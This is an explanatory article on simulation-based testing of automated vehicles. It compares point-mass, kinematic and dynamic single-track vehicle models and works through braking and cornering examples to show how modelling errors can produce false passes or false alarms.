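# Simulation-based testing of automated vehicles: physical models from point masses to full vehicle dynamics

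## How a scenario simulator tests an automated vehicle

Simulation-based testing checks an automated vehicle's software without putting the vehicle on a road. The software drives a simulated car. The simulator calculates how the car moves, what its sensors would register and whether it hits anything, and a fixed rule then marks the run as a pass or a fail. Everything in the run except the software under test is a model. The physical models, which determine how the car moves, grips, slides and crashes, range from a single moving point to a body with suspension, tyres and metal that crumples.

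An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems usually divide the work. Perception software finds objects and road markings in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Localisation software estimates where the vehicle is. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering, braking and acceleration commands. Some newer systems replace part or all of this chain with a single learned mapping from sensor data to driving decisions. The difference hardly matters for the physics, because in both designs the ADS only requests a movement, and the car's brakes, tyres and mass determine how the car actually moves.

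Road driving alone is an impractical way to prove that an automated vehicle is safe. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) reproduces figures from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, based on the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. (A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing this.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet is 20% better than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Some of the evidence may have to be gathered again after a software update, and road testing exposes other people to the failures it is meant to find.

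A simulator can skip the uneventful miles and start a few seconds before the dangerous moment. Engineers can repeat that moment exactly, vary it, and run many copies at once. A simulated mile still isn't equivalent to a real one, because its value as evidence depends on the models behind it. Simulation often comes first, as *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (Geller, Becker and colleagues, 2026) explains. Selected cases then go on to real-world tests, sometimes after stages that mix real hardware with simulated traffic.

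### The scenario

A scenario describes the road, the conditions, the road users and what they do over time. It usually has a few adjustable numbers. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses an emergency-braking scenario with three: the car's target speed, the distance at which a pedestrian starts to cross, and the pedestrian's walking speed. A search program then varies these numbers to look for combinations that make the ADS fail.

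A simple emergency is enough to try out every physical model, from a point mass to a body that crumples. The ego vehicle, which is the simulated vehicle that the system under test drives, is a 1,500 kg car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road. A stationary 2,000 kg car is in the same lane, 35 m ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. The ego vehicle must brake, and the run fails if the cars touch. The road is either dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.9, or wet, with a friction coefficient of 0.5. This coefficient is the ratio of the greatest grip force to the load pressing the tyre on the road, so the wet road offers a little over half the grip of the dry one.

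The simulator calculates whether the ego vehicle stops before it reaches the standing car and, if not, how hard it hits. Tyre grip is the most obvious factor, but the delay before the brakes take effect, the shift of weight onto the front wheels, and any slope in the road may also matter. The standing car's mass has no effect until contact, when it matters a good deal.

### One cycle of a run

The simulator runs the scenario as a loop. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) publish, line by line, the loop used by *AETHER*, a test platform that rebuilds recorded drives as virtual scenes. In the braking example, one cycle of such a loop goes as follows.

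1. The simulator computes what the sensors would register at this instant and sends it to the ADS, together with the ego vehicle's own speed and steering angle. Simpler simulators leave out the sensors and send the true positions of the other road users.
2. The ADS replies. Some systems send steering and braking commands directly. The planners that Li and colleagues tested send a row of points for the car to reach at half-second intervals, and a tracking program turns the points into an acceleration and a steering rate.
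3. The vehicle model turns the command into motion: a new position, speed and heading.
4. The other road users move. In the braking example the only one stands still.
5. The simulator checks for contact. Li and colleagues sweep each vehicle's outline from its old position to its new one, so that a fast car cannot jump through an obstacle between two checks.
6. The clock advances and the cycle begins again, unless a collision or the time limit has ended the run.

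A scenario simulator tests the system in a closed loop, meaning that the system's commands move the vehicle and so change what it senses next. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the system a fixed recording and grade its outputs, so a decision to brake doesn't change the next image. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, a 2025 study of practitioners' needs, found that they use open-loop tests mainly for single components such as perception, and closed-loop tests for the behaviour of the whole system. Most run closed-loop tests in simulation before deployment because physical tests are costly and complex.

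Feedback in the loop can also hide or enlarge an error in the vehicle model. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the car will be slower in the next cycle than a real car would be, and the ADS, receiving the lower speed, may brake less. A model that reproduces a car's response to a fixed series of commands may therefore still give misleading results when a controller chooses the commands. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*.

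### State, degrees of freedom and the time step

The vehicle model carries a state from each cycle to the next. The state is a set of numbers that, together with the commands, is enough to compute what the vehicle does next. Engineers write this as ẋ = f(x, u), where f is the vehicle model, x is the state, u is the command, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. For a point mass braking on a straight road, x needs only two numbers, position and speed.

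More detailed models need more numbers to describe the vehicle's state, because the vehicle can move in more ways. Each independent way of moving is called a degree of freedom. A rigid body, an object that never changes shape, has six. It can move forwards or backwards, sideways, and up or down, and it can pitch, roll and yaw (turn about a vertical axis). MathWorks' *Passenger Vehicle Dynamics Models* includes a car model with fourteen degrees of freedom, six for the body and two for each wheel, which can spin and move up and down. The race-car model of Sagmeister and colleagues also has fourteen, but its state has 35 numbers because it includes speeds as well as positions, and also accounts for delays in the tyres and actuators (the devices that carry out steering and braking commands).

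The time step is the amount of simulated time by which the simulator advances in each update. It is separate from the time the computer takes to calculate the update. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, part of the manual of a widely used open-source driving simulator, opens with this distinction. Li and colleagues use a step of 0.25 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 5 m. The race-car model uses a step of 0.8 ms, during which a car at the same speed travels 16 mm. With one of Li and colleagues' planners, a 0.25 s step took almost two seconds to compute. Nearly all of that time went on images and the planner; moving the vehicles and other road users and checking for collisions took 0.08 s.

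A slow ADS therefore need not spoil a run if the simulated clock pauses until the ADS responds. *Configuring the simulation*, from an older version of CARLA's manual, describes a mode in which the simulator halts at each frame until a command arrives. The developers insist on a fixed time step in this mode, because otherwise the physics engine has to cover all the waiting time in one step and the motion becomes unrealistic.

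### From motion to verdict

The test verdict is the pass or fail that a fixed rule assigns to a simulated run, so the same motion can get different verdicts under different rules. One of the simplest rules is that a run fails if the cars touch. Sorokin and colleagues use stricter ones. When a slower car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle, the run fails if the time to collision, the time left before contact if both vehicles kept their present speeds, falls below 0.5 s. In their highway scenario, the ego vehicle fails if it comes within 0.5 m of another vehicle or remains more than 2 m from its goal. Li and colleagues also consider blame, and do not count a collision against the ADS if the ego vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

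A verdict is also either pass or fail, so a model can be slightly inaccurate and still produce the right one. If the ego vehicle stops with 20 m to spare, a one-metre error in the simulated stopping distance doesn't change the verdict. If it stops with half a metre to spare, the same error can reverse it. The accuracy a model needs therefore depends on how close the scenario comes to the rule's pass/fail threshold.

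### Physical fidelity and visual realism

Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of a real system. A simulator has no single level of fidelity, because its accuracy can differ from one property to another. It may reproduce stopping distances to within centimetres but have no model of glare on a wet road, or the reverse. In *SceneFactory*, which describes a simulator built around vehicle physics, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against judging the physics by how the images look.

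The platform of Li and colleagues produces images that are among the most realistic of their kind, but its car follows a kinematic model, in which the wheels roll without slipping sideways. Such a car could take a bend at several times the acceleration of gravity, so Li and colleagues had to limit how hard it could corner. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) pairs synthetic video from seven cameras with the same type of vehicle model. The opposite combination has a longer history. A planner that receives a list of objects does not need images, and Fadaie reported in 2019 that the simulators of Waymo and Uber did without realistic graphics. Waymo had already simulated 5 billion miles by then.

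Image quality matters when the software under test has to interpret the images. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran one ADS through the same scenario with two sets of images. The ADS failed to complete the drive in all three attempts with CARLA's ordinary graphics, but completed all three with images rendered from a reconstruction of the real place. The trial was small, but the failure went away when the images changed, so better vehicle physics would not have fixed it.

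### False confidence and false alarms

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated result and the corresponding real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found far more work on narrowing the gap than on measuring it. They distinguish two kinds of test error that the gap can cause. False confidence occurs when the simulator makes the task easier than it is in reality, so the ADS passes a test that the real vehicle would fail. False alarms are failures that would never occur on the road, and they arise when the simulator makes the task harder or is inaccurate in some other way that causes a failure. In the braking example, giving the wet road the dry road's friction coefficient could cause false confidence, while making the brakes respond too slowly could cause a false alarm.

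Zhu and colleagues trained two driving programs by trial and error under conditions that matched except for the vehicle model. One program learned on a kinematic model, and the other on a detailed model with a jointed body, suspension and wheels in physical contact with the road. They then tested each program on both models, with 624 simulated cars on road layouts not used in training. The program trained on the kinematic model brought every car to its goal on that model, but only 47.3% of them on the detailed one. The other program collided with other vehicles in 4.6% of cases on the detailed model and in 48.2% on the kinematic one, because it steered against forces that the kinematic model lacks. A tester with only the kinematic model would have missed the first program's failures and overestimated how often the second one collides.

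That experiment used a second simulator as its benchmark, and programs that learn by trial and error tend to adapt to the quirks of the simulator they trained in. Its percentages therefore don't indicate how often an ADS developed on real vehicles would get a wrong verdict. The same mechanism should still affect such an ADS, because a controller tuned to one set of forces responds incorrectly to another.

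Sorokin and colleagues, who compare fast, simple simulators with slow, detailed ones, treat a missed failure as more serious than a spurious one, which only wastes effort. A missed failure is also harder to detect because the run looks like any other pass, whereas an engineer can examine a spurious failure and repeat the run in a better simulator.

### The levels of vehicle model

According to *DynLimit* (2026), a benchmark for driving where vehicle dynamics are critical, closed-loop driving simulators differ mainly in how faithfully they model the vehicle and how much of the evaluation they handle. Interpreting a result requires knowing which vehicle model produced it. One simulator may contain several models. Geller and colleagues note that the vehicle under test usually gets the most detailed model, while simpler models control the surrounding traffic.

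*CommonRoad*, a collection of test problems for motion planning by Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger, arranges four common vehicle models from simple to complex. The simulator BeamNG uses a fifth, in which a car can change shape. It builds vehicles from small masses called nodes, connected by beams that can deform and break. BeamNG's *Beams* describes these beams as springs with damping.

| Model | What the car consists of | What it adds |
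|---|---|---|
| Point mass | A moving point | Position, velocity and a limit on acceleration |
| Kinematic single-track | One front and one rear wheel that roll without slipping sideways | A heading, a steering angle and a smallest turning circle |
| Dynamic single-track | The same two wheels, with a rigid body that tyre forces move | Sideways slip, so that the car can point one way and travel another |
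| Multi-body | Several linked masses with suspension and separate wheels | Pitch, roll and a different load on each wheel |
| Soft-body | Many small masses joined by springs that can bend and break | Damage and lasting changes of shape |

Each step down the table requires more knowledge of the particular car. Sagmeister and colleagues had the setup data of the race car they modelled, but not its tyre characteristics or exact suspension geometry, so they estimated these by adjusting the model until the simulated car behaved like the recorded one under the same control software.

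## Vehicles as moving points and as rolling wheels

Many vehicles in a simulated scene have no physical model. At each time step, the simulator moves them to the next position in a script or a recording of real traffic. The ego vehicle needs a physical model because it has to respond to commands that are not known in advance. The two simplest models that can do this treat the vehicle as a moving point or as a pair of rolling wheels.

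### Scripted and replayed vehicles

A scripted vehicle follows instructions from the scenario's author. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes how many scenario languages let a simulator directly give a vehicle a new position and speed when a condition is met, whether or not a real vehicle could make the change. If a script stops a car from 20 m/s within one time step of 0.05 s, the deceleration is 400 m/s². The dry road in the braking example allows only about 8.8 m/s², so an ADS that hits this car has failed a test that could not occur on a real road.

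Recorded motion has the advantage that a real car once drove it. But the simulator replays the positions without the forces behind them, so the motion stays the same when the tester changes the conditions. A car that cornered at 7 m/s² on a dry road will do so again on a wet one, where a friction coefficient of 0.5 supports at most 4.9 m/s². The motion also stays the same when the ego vehicle departs from the recording. Suppose a replayed car follows 20 m behind the ego vehicle, both travel at 20 m/s, and neither braked in the recording. If the ADS now brakes as hard as the dry road allows, the replayed car hits the ego vehicle 2.1 s later at a relative speed of almost 19 m/s.

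To measure how often such collisions occur, Li and colleagues ran 656 episodes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic. In reactive traffic, each vehicle keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes. Collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault ended 195 episodes under replay and nine with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the ego vehicle, so even a mild departure from the recording can be enough. Collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be chance. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated road users, also reports many collisions under replay once the automated vehicle leaves the recorded path. It also reports that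 the traffic models that imitate recordings most closely do not always react best.

Replay also limits which scenarios a tester can build. Queiroz and colleagues found that predefined trajectories could effectively express only four of eighteen types of situation that precede crashes between vehicles. The types came from a catalogue by the US road safety agency. Lane changes and crossing paths were especially impractical, because the other vehicle has to time its move to an ego vehicle whose timing varies.

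None of this matters for the standing car in the braking example, because it stays still until something hits it. Scripts are also easy to repeat exactly, which is useful when the other vehicle only has to behave the same way in every run.

### The point-mass model

In two dimensions, Althoff and colleagues define the point-mass model of their CommonRoad benchmarks as follows:

s̈x = ax

s̈y = ay

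√(ax² + ay²) ≤ amax

Here sx and sy are the coordinates of the point, and the two dots mean the second derivative with respect to time, which is acceleration. The inputs are the accelerations ax and ay. The simulator adds up the acceleration over time to get the velocity, then adds up the velocity to get the position.

The third line is the friction circle, or Kamm's circle. On a flat road, the tyres can push the car with a force of at most μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m is the car's mass and g is 9.81 m/s². Dividing by the mass gives amax = μg, so the ego vehicle's 1,500 kg cancels out. The limit is 8.8 m/s² on the dry road and 4.9 m/s² on the wet one. If we draw ax and ay as the axes of a graph, the permitted combinations fill a circle of that radius.

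Braking and cornering therefore share the same grip, so a car that brakes at the limit has none left for steering. A car that corners at 3 m/s² on the wet road can brake at up to √(4.9² − 3²) = 3.9 m/s².

This is enough to run the braking example. A point that slows from speed v at a constant deceleration μg stops after a distance of v²/(2μg). From 20 m/s on the dry road, this is 22.7 m, so the ego vehicle stops with 12.3 m to spare. On the wet road, it would need 40.8 m but has only 35 m, so its speed at contact is √(v² − 2μg × 35) = √(400 − 343), or about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h).

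The result changes from fail to pass at a friction coefficient of 0.58. At 0.6, the car stops with a metre to spare, so a tester who knows only that the wet road's coefficient is between 0.5 and 0.6 cannot tell whether the ADS should pass. A better vehicle model would not remove that uncertainty. The calculation is also a best case, because it assumes full braking from the first instant. A delay of 0.6 s would use up the margin on the dry road.

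### What a point leaves out

A point has no heading, so its direction of travel doesn't depend on which way a car would be facing. It can set off sideways from a standstill, and at 1 m/s on the dry road it can follow a circle with a radius of 11 cm. Althoff and colleagues give parking as an example where a point-mass model is inadequate because it has no minimum turning circle, even though the tyres are nowhere near their limit. The friction circle also lets the point accelerate as hard as it can brake. On the dry road, it could reach 100 km/h in about three seconds, which few family cars can do.

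At higher speeds, the point's lack of a heading matters most when the ADS swerves. On the wet road, the point cannot stop in time, but it can go round the stationary car. If it uses all its 4.9 m/s² of acceleration sideways, it moves 2 m to the side in 0.9 s, while travelling 18 m forwards. A real car might also manage the swerve, but less easily, because its front wheels have to turn first and then its body has to rotate.

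The car's rotation changes how much of the road's width it takes up. After 0.9 s, the point is travelling at about 12° to the lane. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide reaches almost half a metre further to each side when it faces in this direction than when it faces straight ahead. If the simulator checks for contact using a box that stays parallel to the lane, it can miss a corner touching a car in the next lane. Turning the box to match the direction of travel helps at higher speeds, but at very low speeds the point can change direction almost instantly, and the box would turn just as abruptly.

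### The kinematic single-track model

The kinematic single-track model treats the car like a bicycle whose wheels never slip sideways. Its equations in CommonRoad are:

δ̇ = vδ

Ψ̇ = (v / l) tan δ

v̇ = along

ṡx = v cos Ψ

ṡy = v sin Ψ

The five state variables are the steering angle δ, the heading Ψ, the speed v and the two position coordinates. The inputs are the steering rate v_δ and the acceleration a_long along the car's axis. The only property of the car in the equations is its wheelbase l, the distance between the axles.

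The second equation gives the rate at which the car turns. Dividing the speed by this rate gives the radius of the turn, l / tan δ, which does not depend on speed. In this model, a given steering angle therefore produces the same circle at walking pace as at motorway speed.

Several limits keep the inputs and the state within what a car can do:

- The steering angle has a maximum, which sets the smallest turning circle.
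- The steering rate has a maximum, so the wheels take time to turn. Althoff and colleagues left out two older models, the Dubins car and the Reeds-Shepp car, because they require the steering angle to change infinitely fast.
- Above a certain speed vS, engine power limits the acceleration to amax × vS / v. Power is force times speed, so at twice vS the car can accelerate only half as hard. Braking keeps the full amax at every speed.
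- The friction circle still applies, with vΨ̇ as the sideways acceleration.

Steering limits how tightly a vehicle can turn at low speed, and tyre grip limits it at higher speed. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and front wheels that turn by up to 37°, the smallest radius the steering allows is 3.6 m. On the dry road, the tyres can hold that radius up to about 5.6 m/s (20 km/h). The point-mass model has no steering limit, so its main fault is at low speed, where it allows turns tighter than the steering can produce.

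On a straight road with zero steering angle, the kinematic single-track model reduces to a point mass, so the braking example gives the same results as before.

### Why the reference point matters

A model's coordinates refer to one point on the car, and publications differ on which. CommonRoad uses the rear wheel, which keeps the equations short because a wheel that neither steers nor slips can only move in the direction the car faces.

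Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, a 2015 paper, use the centre of mass instead. That point moves at an angle β to the car's axis, so the equations become:

ẋ = v cos(Ψ + β)

ẏ = v sin(Ψ + β)

Ψ̇ = (v / lr) sin β

β = arctan( lr / (lf + lr) × tan δ )

Here x and y are the coordinates of the centre of mass, and lf and lr are its distances from the front and rear axles. The slip angle β is the angle between the direction the vehicle points and the direction it moves. In this model β comes purely from geometry, since no tyre slides.

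The equations for the rear axle and those for the centre of mass describe the same motion, but the two points move at different speeds in a tight turn. Kong and colleagues' test car, a Hyundai Azera, has its centre of mass 1.74 m ahead of the rear axle. With the front wheels at 37°, the rear axle follows a circle of radius 3.8 m and the centre of mass one of 4.2 m, so the centre of mass travels 10% faster. Using the speed of one point in the equations for the other therefore makes the simulated car turn at the wrong rate. At small steering angles, the difference is negligible.

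An error in position is worse, because it affects every run. If the vehicle model outputs the position of the rear axle and the collision checker treats it as the centre of mass, the outline of a car like the Azera sits 1.74 m too far back. In the braking example with a friction coefficient of 0.57, the ego vehicle hits the standing car at about 3 m/s, but the misplaced outline stops a metre short of it, so the ADS passes the test.

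The same care applies when engineers compare a model with a real car. In *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) used a car whose position sensor was 0.4 m behind its centre of mass, so they had to convert each predicted position before measuring its error.

### A bend that the wet road cannot support

Suppose the ADS, still at 20 m/s, turns the front wheels by 0.05 rad, or just under 3°. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m, the kinematic model follows a circle with a radius of 54 m. The sideways acceleration, v²/R, is 7.4 m/s². The dry road can supply this, but the wet road can supply only 4.9 m/s². This is a plausible command, equivalent to turning the steering wheel by about 50° in the Nissan Leaf that Aertssen and colleagues drove, which has the same wheelbase.

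The five equations contain no friction coefficient, so without the friction-circle limit the simulated car takes this bend on any surface, including ice. Althoff and colleagues note that other publications often omit some of the limits. They ask researchers to report any omission because it makes the planning problem easier.

Even with the limit in place, the model has no equation for what happens when a command exceeds it. A planning benchmark can reject the plan as invalid, but a closed-loop simulator still has to move the car. One way is to reduce the steering angle to the largest that the grip allows, which is 0.033 rad here and gives a circle of 82 m radius. After one second, this car is 1.2 m further out than the car without the limit, which could put it in another lane. The motion is still unrealistic because the car follows the wider circle exactly and responds at once when the ADS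 straightens the wheels, while a real car's tyres would be slipping.

### Kong and colleagues' experiment

At moderate speeds and over short times, the slip-free assumption adds little error. Kong and colleagues drove the Azera round a winding test track in California, at an average of 13.8 m/s and at most 17.1 m/s, and recorded its motion. They then started the slip-free model from a measured state, fed it the measured inputs, and compared the predicted position with the real one after 200, 400, 600 and 800 ms, repeating this for as many starting points as the recording allowed. For comparison, they also ran a dynamic single-track model, which allows sideways slip. Each model advanced in time steps of either 100 or 200 ms. The table gives the mean position errors in metres.

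| Model and time step | After 200 ms | After 400 ms | After 600 ms | After 800 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic, 100 ms | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Kinematic, 200 ms | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Dynamic, 100 ms | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Dynamic, 200 ms | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The two models have similar errors for the first 400 ms. By 800 ms, with the shorter time step, the kinematic model's error is 48% larger than the other model's. Both errors are small for a car that covers 11 m in that time, and some of the error may come from the measurements. The positioning system was accurate to about 2 cm in its best mode but only to about 40 cm in its other mode.

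Oddly, the longer time step made the kinematic model more accurate. A longer step normally makes a calculation less accurate, as it did for the dynamic model. The explanation is that the program moved the car using Euler's method. In each step, this method moves the car in a straight line along its starting heading and only then updates the heading, so in a bend the simulated car always turns a little late and runs wide.

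On a bend that requires a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s², a car that follows the kinematic equations exactly moves about 1.28 m sideways in 0.8 s. Simulating the same motion with n Euler steps underestimates this distance by a fraction of roughly 1/n. Eight steps of 100 ms give 1.12 m, and four steps of 200 ms give 0.96 m.

A real car with slipping front tyres also runs wide, which engineers call understeer. The kinematic model has no understeer, so it turns too tightly, and the numerical error pushes it back towards the truth. The two errors partly cancel. This is luck rather than accuracy. The numerical error depends on the time step and the slip depends on the tyres, so a different car or a wetter road would upset the balance. An engineer who shortened the step to improve the simulation would, in this case, have made its predictions worse. (A time step that is too long can also make a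 simulation unstable, which is a separate problem.)

Kong and colleagues then built a controller around the kinematic model and used it to drive the car. In a right turn at up to 6 m/s, the car stayed within 3 cm of its path on average. On a weaving course with bends 4 m to either side, its average error was 0.41 m at 10 m/s and 1.08 m at 15 m/s. Judging by the shape of the course, sideways acceleration peaked at about 1.6 m/s² at the lower speed and 3.6 m/s² at the higher. The car consistently turned wider than the controller predicted, though other factors, including sensor noise and the controller's planning horizon, also contributed to the error.

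The kinematic model is also practical because it needs only the distances lf and lr, which are easy to measure, and because it works at a standstill. The usual tyre models divide by the car's speed, so they fail in stop-and-go traffic unless engineers add a correction.

### The limit of half the available grip

The best-known rule for when to trust the kinematic model is that sideways acceleration should stay below 0.5μg, half of what the friction circle allows. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018) give this rule in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, taking it from a comparison they had published the year before.

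Polack and colleagues tested the validity of the kinematic model by comparing steering angles. In this model, a curve of a given radius requires the same steering angle at any speed. They drove a more detailed simulated car round curves of constant radius at various speeds and recorded the steering angle it needed. This car had nine degrees of freedom: three for its motion along the road, two for the roll and pitch of the body, and one for the spin of each wheel. Its tyres could slip, and its weight could shift between them. They counted the kinematic model as valid as long as the two angles agreed. They chose curves because a car is most likely to slip there.

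Their purpose was to stop a planner from producing impossible paths. A planner often uses a kinematic model itself, because it has to search through many possible paths several times a second. If it plans outside the range where that model is valid, the controller receives a path that the car cannot follow. When the simulator moves the car with the same kinematic model, the simulated car can follow such a path perfectly, and the ADS passes the test with a plan that would fail on a road.

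In the braking example, the rule limits lateral acceleration to 4.4 m/s² on the dry road and 2.5 m/s² on the wet one. At 20 m/s, curves must therefore have a radius of at least 91 m in the dry and 163 m in the wet. The 54 m bend breaks the rule on both surfaces, even though the dry road has enough grip for it. To swerve round the standing car, the ego vehicle must move 2 m to the side and straighten up again. On the wet road this takes 36 m at 2.5 m/s², but only 35 m is available. Using all the grip, it would take 26 m. Most swerves that would avoid a collision in the wet are therefore outside the range in which the rule allows this model to be used.

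The rule has spread well beyond its original use. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021), which covers emergency obstacle avoidance, presents it as a measurable way to choose between a kinematic model and a more complex one. But the rule came from one simulated car, and the later tests on real cars only partly support it.

Aertssen and colleagues provide the most direct check of the rule, although they did not set out to test it. They drove the Leaf in steady circles with a radius of about 23 m. Every 100 ms, they started the kinematic model from the measured state and used the measured steering and changes in speed to predict the next five seconds of motion. The table gives the model's errors in metres, averaged over each five-second prediction and then over all the starting points.

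| Sideways acceleration | Mean error along the path | Mean error to the side |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 4 m/s² | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| 6 m/s² | 2.49 | 2.88 |

The tyres had a peak friction coefficient of about 1 on a test machine. If the road gave the same grip, the rule would put the limit at 4.9 m/s². The error grows quickly above that limit, but it already exceeds a metre at 4 m/s². The model always errs towards the inside of the circle, as expected of a model without understeer.

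A test in *Accuracy Evaluation of a Lightweight Analytic Vehicle Dynamics Model for Maneuver Planning* (Ziehn, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) looks more favourable. It used a slip-free model to calculate the steering-wheel angle from the recorded path of a VW e-Golf. The car reached lateral accelerations of more than 7.5 m/s² at speeds of up to 48 km/h. The calculated angle was close to the real one most of the time, and was more than 5% too small only in two periods of hard cornering, when the car was probably understeering.

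The two findings are compatible because a small steering error grows into a large position error. On a 23 m circle at 4 m/s², a car that turns 5% too tightly is about 2 m out of place after five seconds. In a closed-loop simulation, the ADS would correct the drift, so the position error would stay smaller, but the steering command would still differ from the one a real car needs. The tolerable error depends on the test. An error of 1.2 m matters a great deal beside a parked car but may not matter on an empty road.

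Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, looked for a similar boundary in about 45 minutes of driving in an Audi A6. Errors were noticeably larger in drives that peaked at 4.9 m/s², about half of g, than in drives that peaked at 4.1 m/s². The study tested four dynamic models but not the kinematic one, so the result doesn't confirm the rule itself. It does suggest that cars become harder to model at about this point, whichever simple model one uses.

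The friction coefficient μ is the least certain part of the rule. Polack and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 in their 2018 tests and left slippery roads to future work. None of the three tests on real cars was designed to compare surfaces with different grip. Scaling the limit with μ is reasonable, since a tyre reaches its maximum force sooner on a wet road, but the wet-road figure of 2.5 m/s² is an extrapolation. Polack and colleagues also warn that the limit may be too strict in an emergency, when a car may need all its grip, and suggest switching to a more complex model in those cases.

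## Vehicles as rigid bodies moved by tyre forces

The dynamic single-track model keeps the two-wheel layout but lets the wheels slip sideways. Steering changes the force on the front tyre, and the tyre forces then push and rotate the car according to Newton's laws, whereas in the kinematic model the steering angle directly sets how fast the car turns. The dynamic model therefore needs the car's mass m and its yaw inertia Iz, which measures how hard it is to start or stop the car's rotation.

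The state also gains two variables, the sideways velocity vy and the yaw rate ω (the rate at which the heading changes). In the dynamic model, these build up over time instead of following immediately from the speed and the steering angle, as they do in the kinematic model.

### Slip angles and tyre forces

A rolling tyre pushes a car sideways only when the tyre has a slip angle, α. The rubber touching the road then bends sideways and pushes back. At small slip angles, most of that rubber still grips the road.

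CommonRoad's *Dynamic Bicycle Model* first works out how each axle moves. If the centre of mass moves sideways at vy while the car turns at ω, the front axle moves sideways at vy + lf ω and the rear axle at vy − lr ω, where lf and lr are again the distances from the centre of mass to the axles. Comparing these velocities with the forward velocity vx gives each axle's direction of travel. Subtracting the direction in which the wheel points gives the slip angles:

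αf = arctan((vy + lf ω) / vx) − δ

αr = arctan((vy − lr ω) / vx)

The steering angle δ appears only in the first line because the rear wheels do not steer. The simplest tyre model, the linear tyre, makes the sideways force proportional to the slip angle:

Ff = −Kf αf

Fr = −Kr αr

The constant K is the cornering stiffness, in newtons per radian. The minus sign means that the force opposes the sideways motion.

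Publications define this constant in different ways, so a value copied from one model can be wrong in another. Kong and colleagues give the stiffness of one tyre and double the force. *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the stiffness of a whole axle as a negative number and omits the minus sign from the force equation. CommonRoad's *BMW 3* lists a coefficient of 21.9 per radian, which the model multiplies by the load on the axle. An engineer who mistakes a one-tyre value for a whole-axle value halves the stiffness of the simulated car.

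### The force and moment balances

The tyre forces change the car's motion through three equations:

v̇x = a + ω vy − (Ff sin δ) / m

v̇y = −ω vx + (Ff cos δ + Fr) / m

ω̇ = (lf Ff cos δ − lr Fr) / Iz

The first two equations are Newton's second law along and across the car. The input a is the acceleration that the engine or brakes provide, and Ff sin δ is the small part of the front tyre's force that points backwards when the wheel is turned. The terms ω vy and −ω vx appear because vx and vy are velocities along the car's own axes, which rotate with the car. In a steady bend v̇y is zero, so the tyres together provide the force m ω vx needed to keep the car on its circle.

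The third equation balances moments. The front force acts a distance lf ahead of the centre of mass and turns the car into the bend, while the rear force acts lr behind it and turns the car the other way.

The simulator then converts the velocities into movement over the ground:

ẋ = vx cos Ψ − vy sin Ψ

ẏ = vx sin Ψ + vy cos Ψ

Together with Ψ̇ = ω and the steering rate as an input, these equations give a model with seven state variables, two more than the kinematic one.

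### A bend worked through

The hatchback that Ge and colleagues modelled has a mass of 1,412 kg, a yaw inertia of 1,537 kg m² and a wheelbase of 2.91 m. Its centre of mass is 1.06 m behind the front axle. The cornering stiffness is 128,916 N/rad at the front and 85,944 N/rad at the rear. Suppose the car is travelling straight at 20 m/s when the front wheels suddenly turn by 0.05 rad, the same angle as in the earlier example of a bend.

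At first, only the front tyres have a slip angle. They push the car sideways with 6,400 N, which accelerates it at 4.6 m/s² and starts to rotate it. The rotation swings the rear axle outwards, so the rear tyres also develop a slip angle and a sideways force, which slows the rise in yaw rate. After about 0.2 s, or 4 m of travel, the yaw rate has almost reached its final value. A larger yaw inertia would delay this without changing the radius of the final circle.

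That circle has a radius of 66 m. The kinematic model gives 58 m for this car.

The two models also differ in the direction the car points. In the kinematic model, the centre of mass travels 1.8° further into this bend than the nose points, at every speed. In the dynamic model, this angle shrinks as speed rises and reaches zero at 17.6 m/s. At 20 m/s, the nose points half a degree further into the bend than the car travels. A collision checker that assumes the kinematic angle therefore misaligns the car's outline by about two degrees at that speed, which shifts each end of a 4.5 m car by about 8 cm.

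### Understeer and oversteer

The hatchback understeers because its front tyres slip more than its rear tyres, 2.4° against 2.1° in this bend. A car oversteers when its rear tyres slip more, and it then turns more tightly than it would without slip at the same steering angle. If the front and rear tyres slip equally, the car is neutral and follows the kinematic radius.

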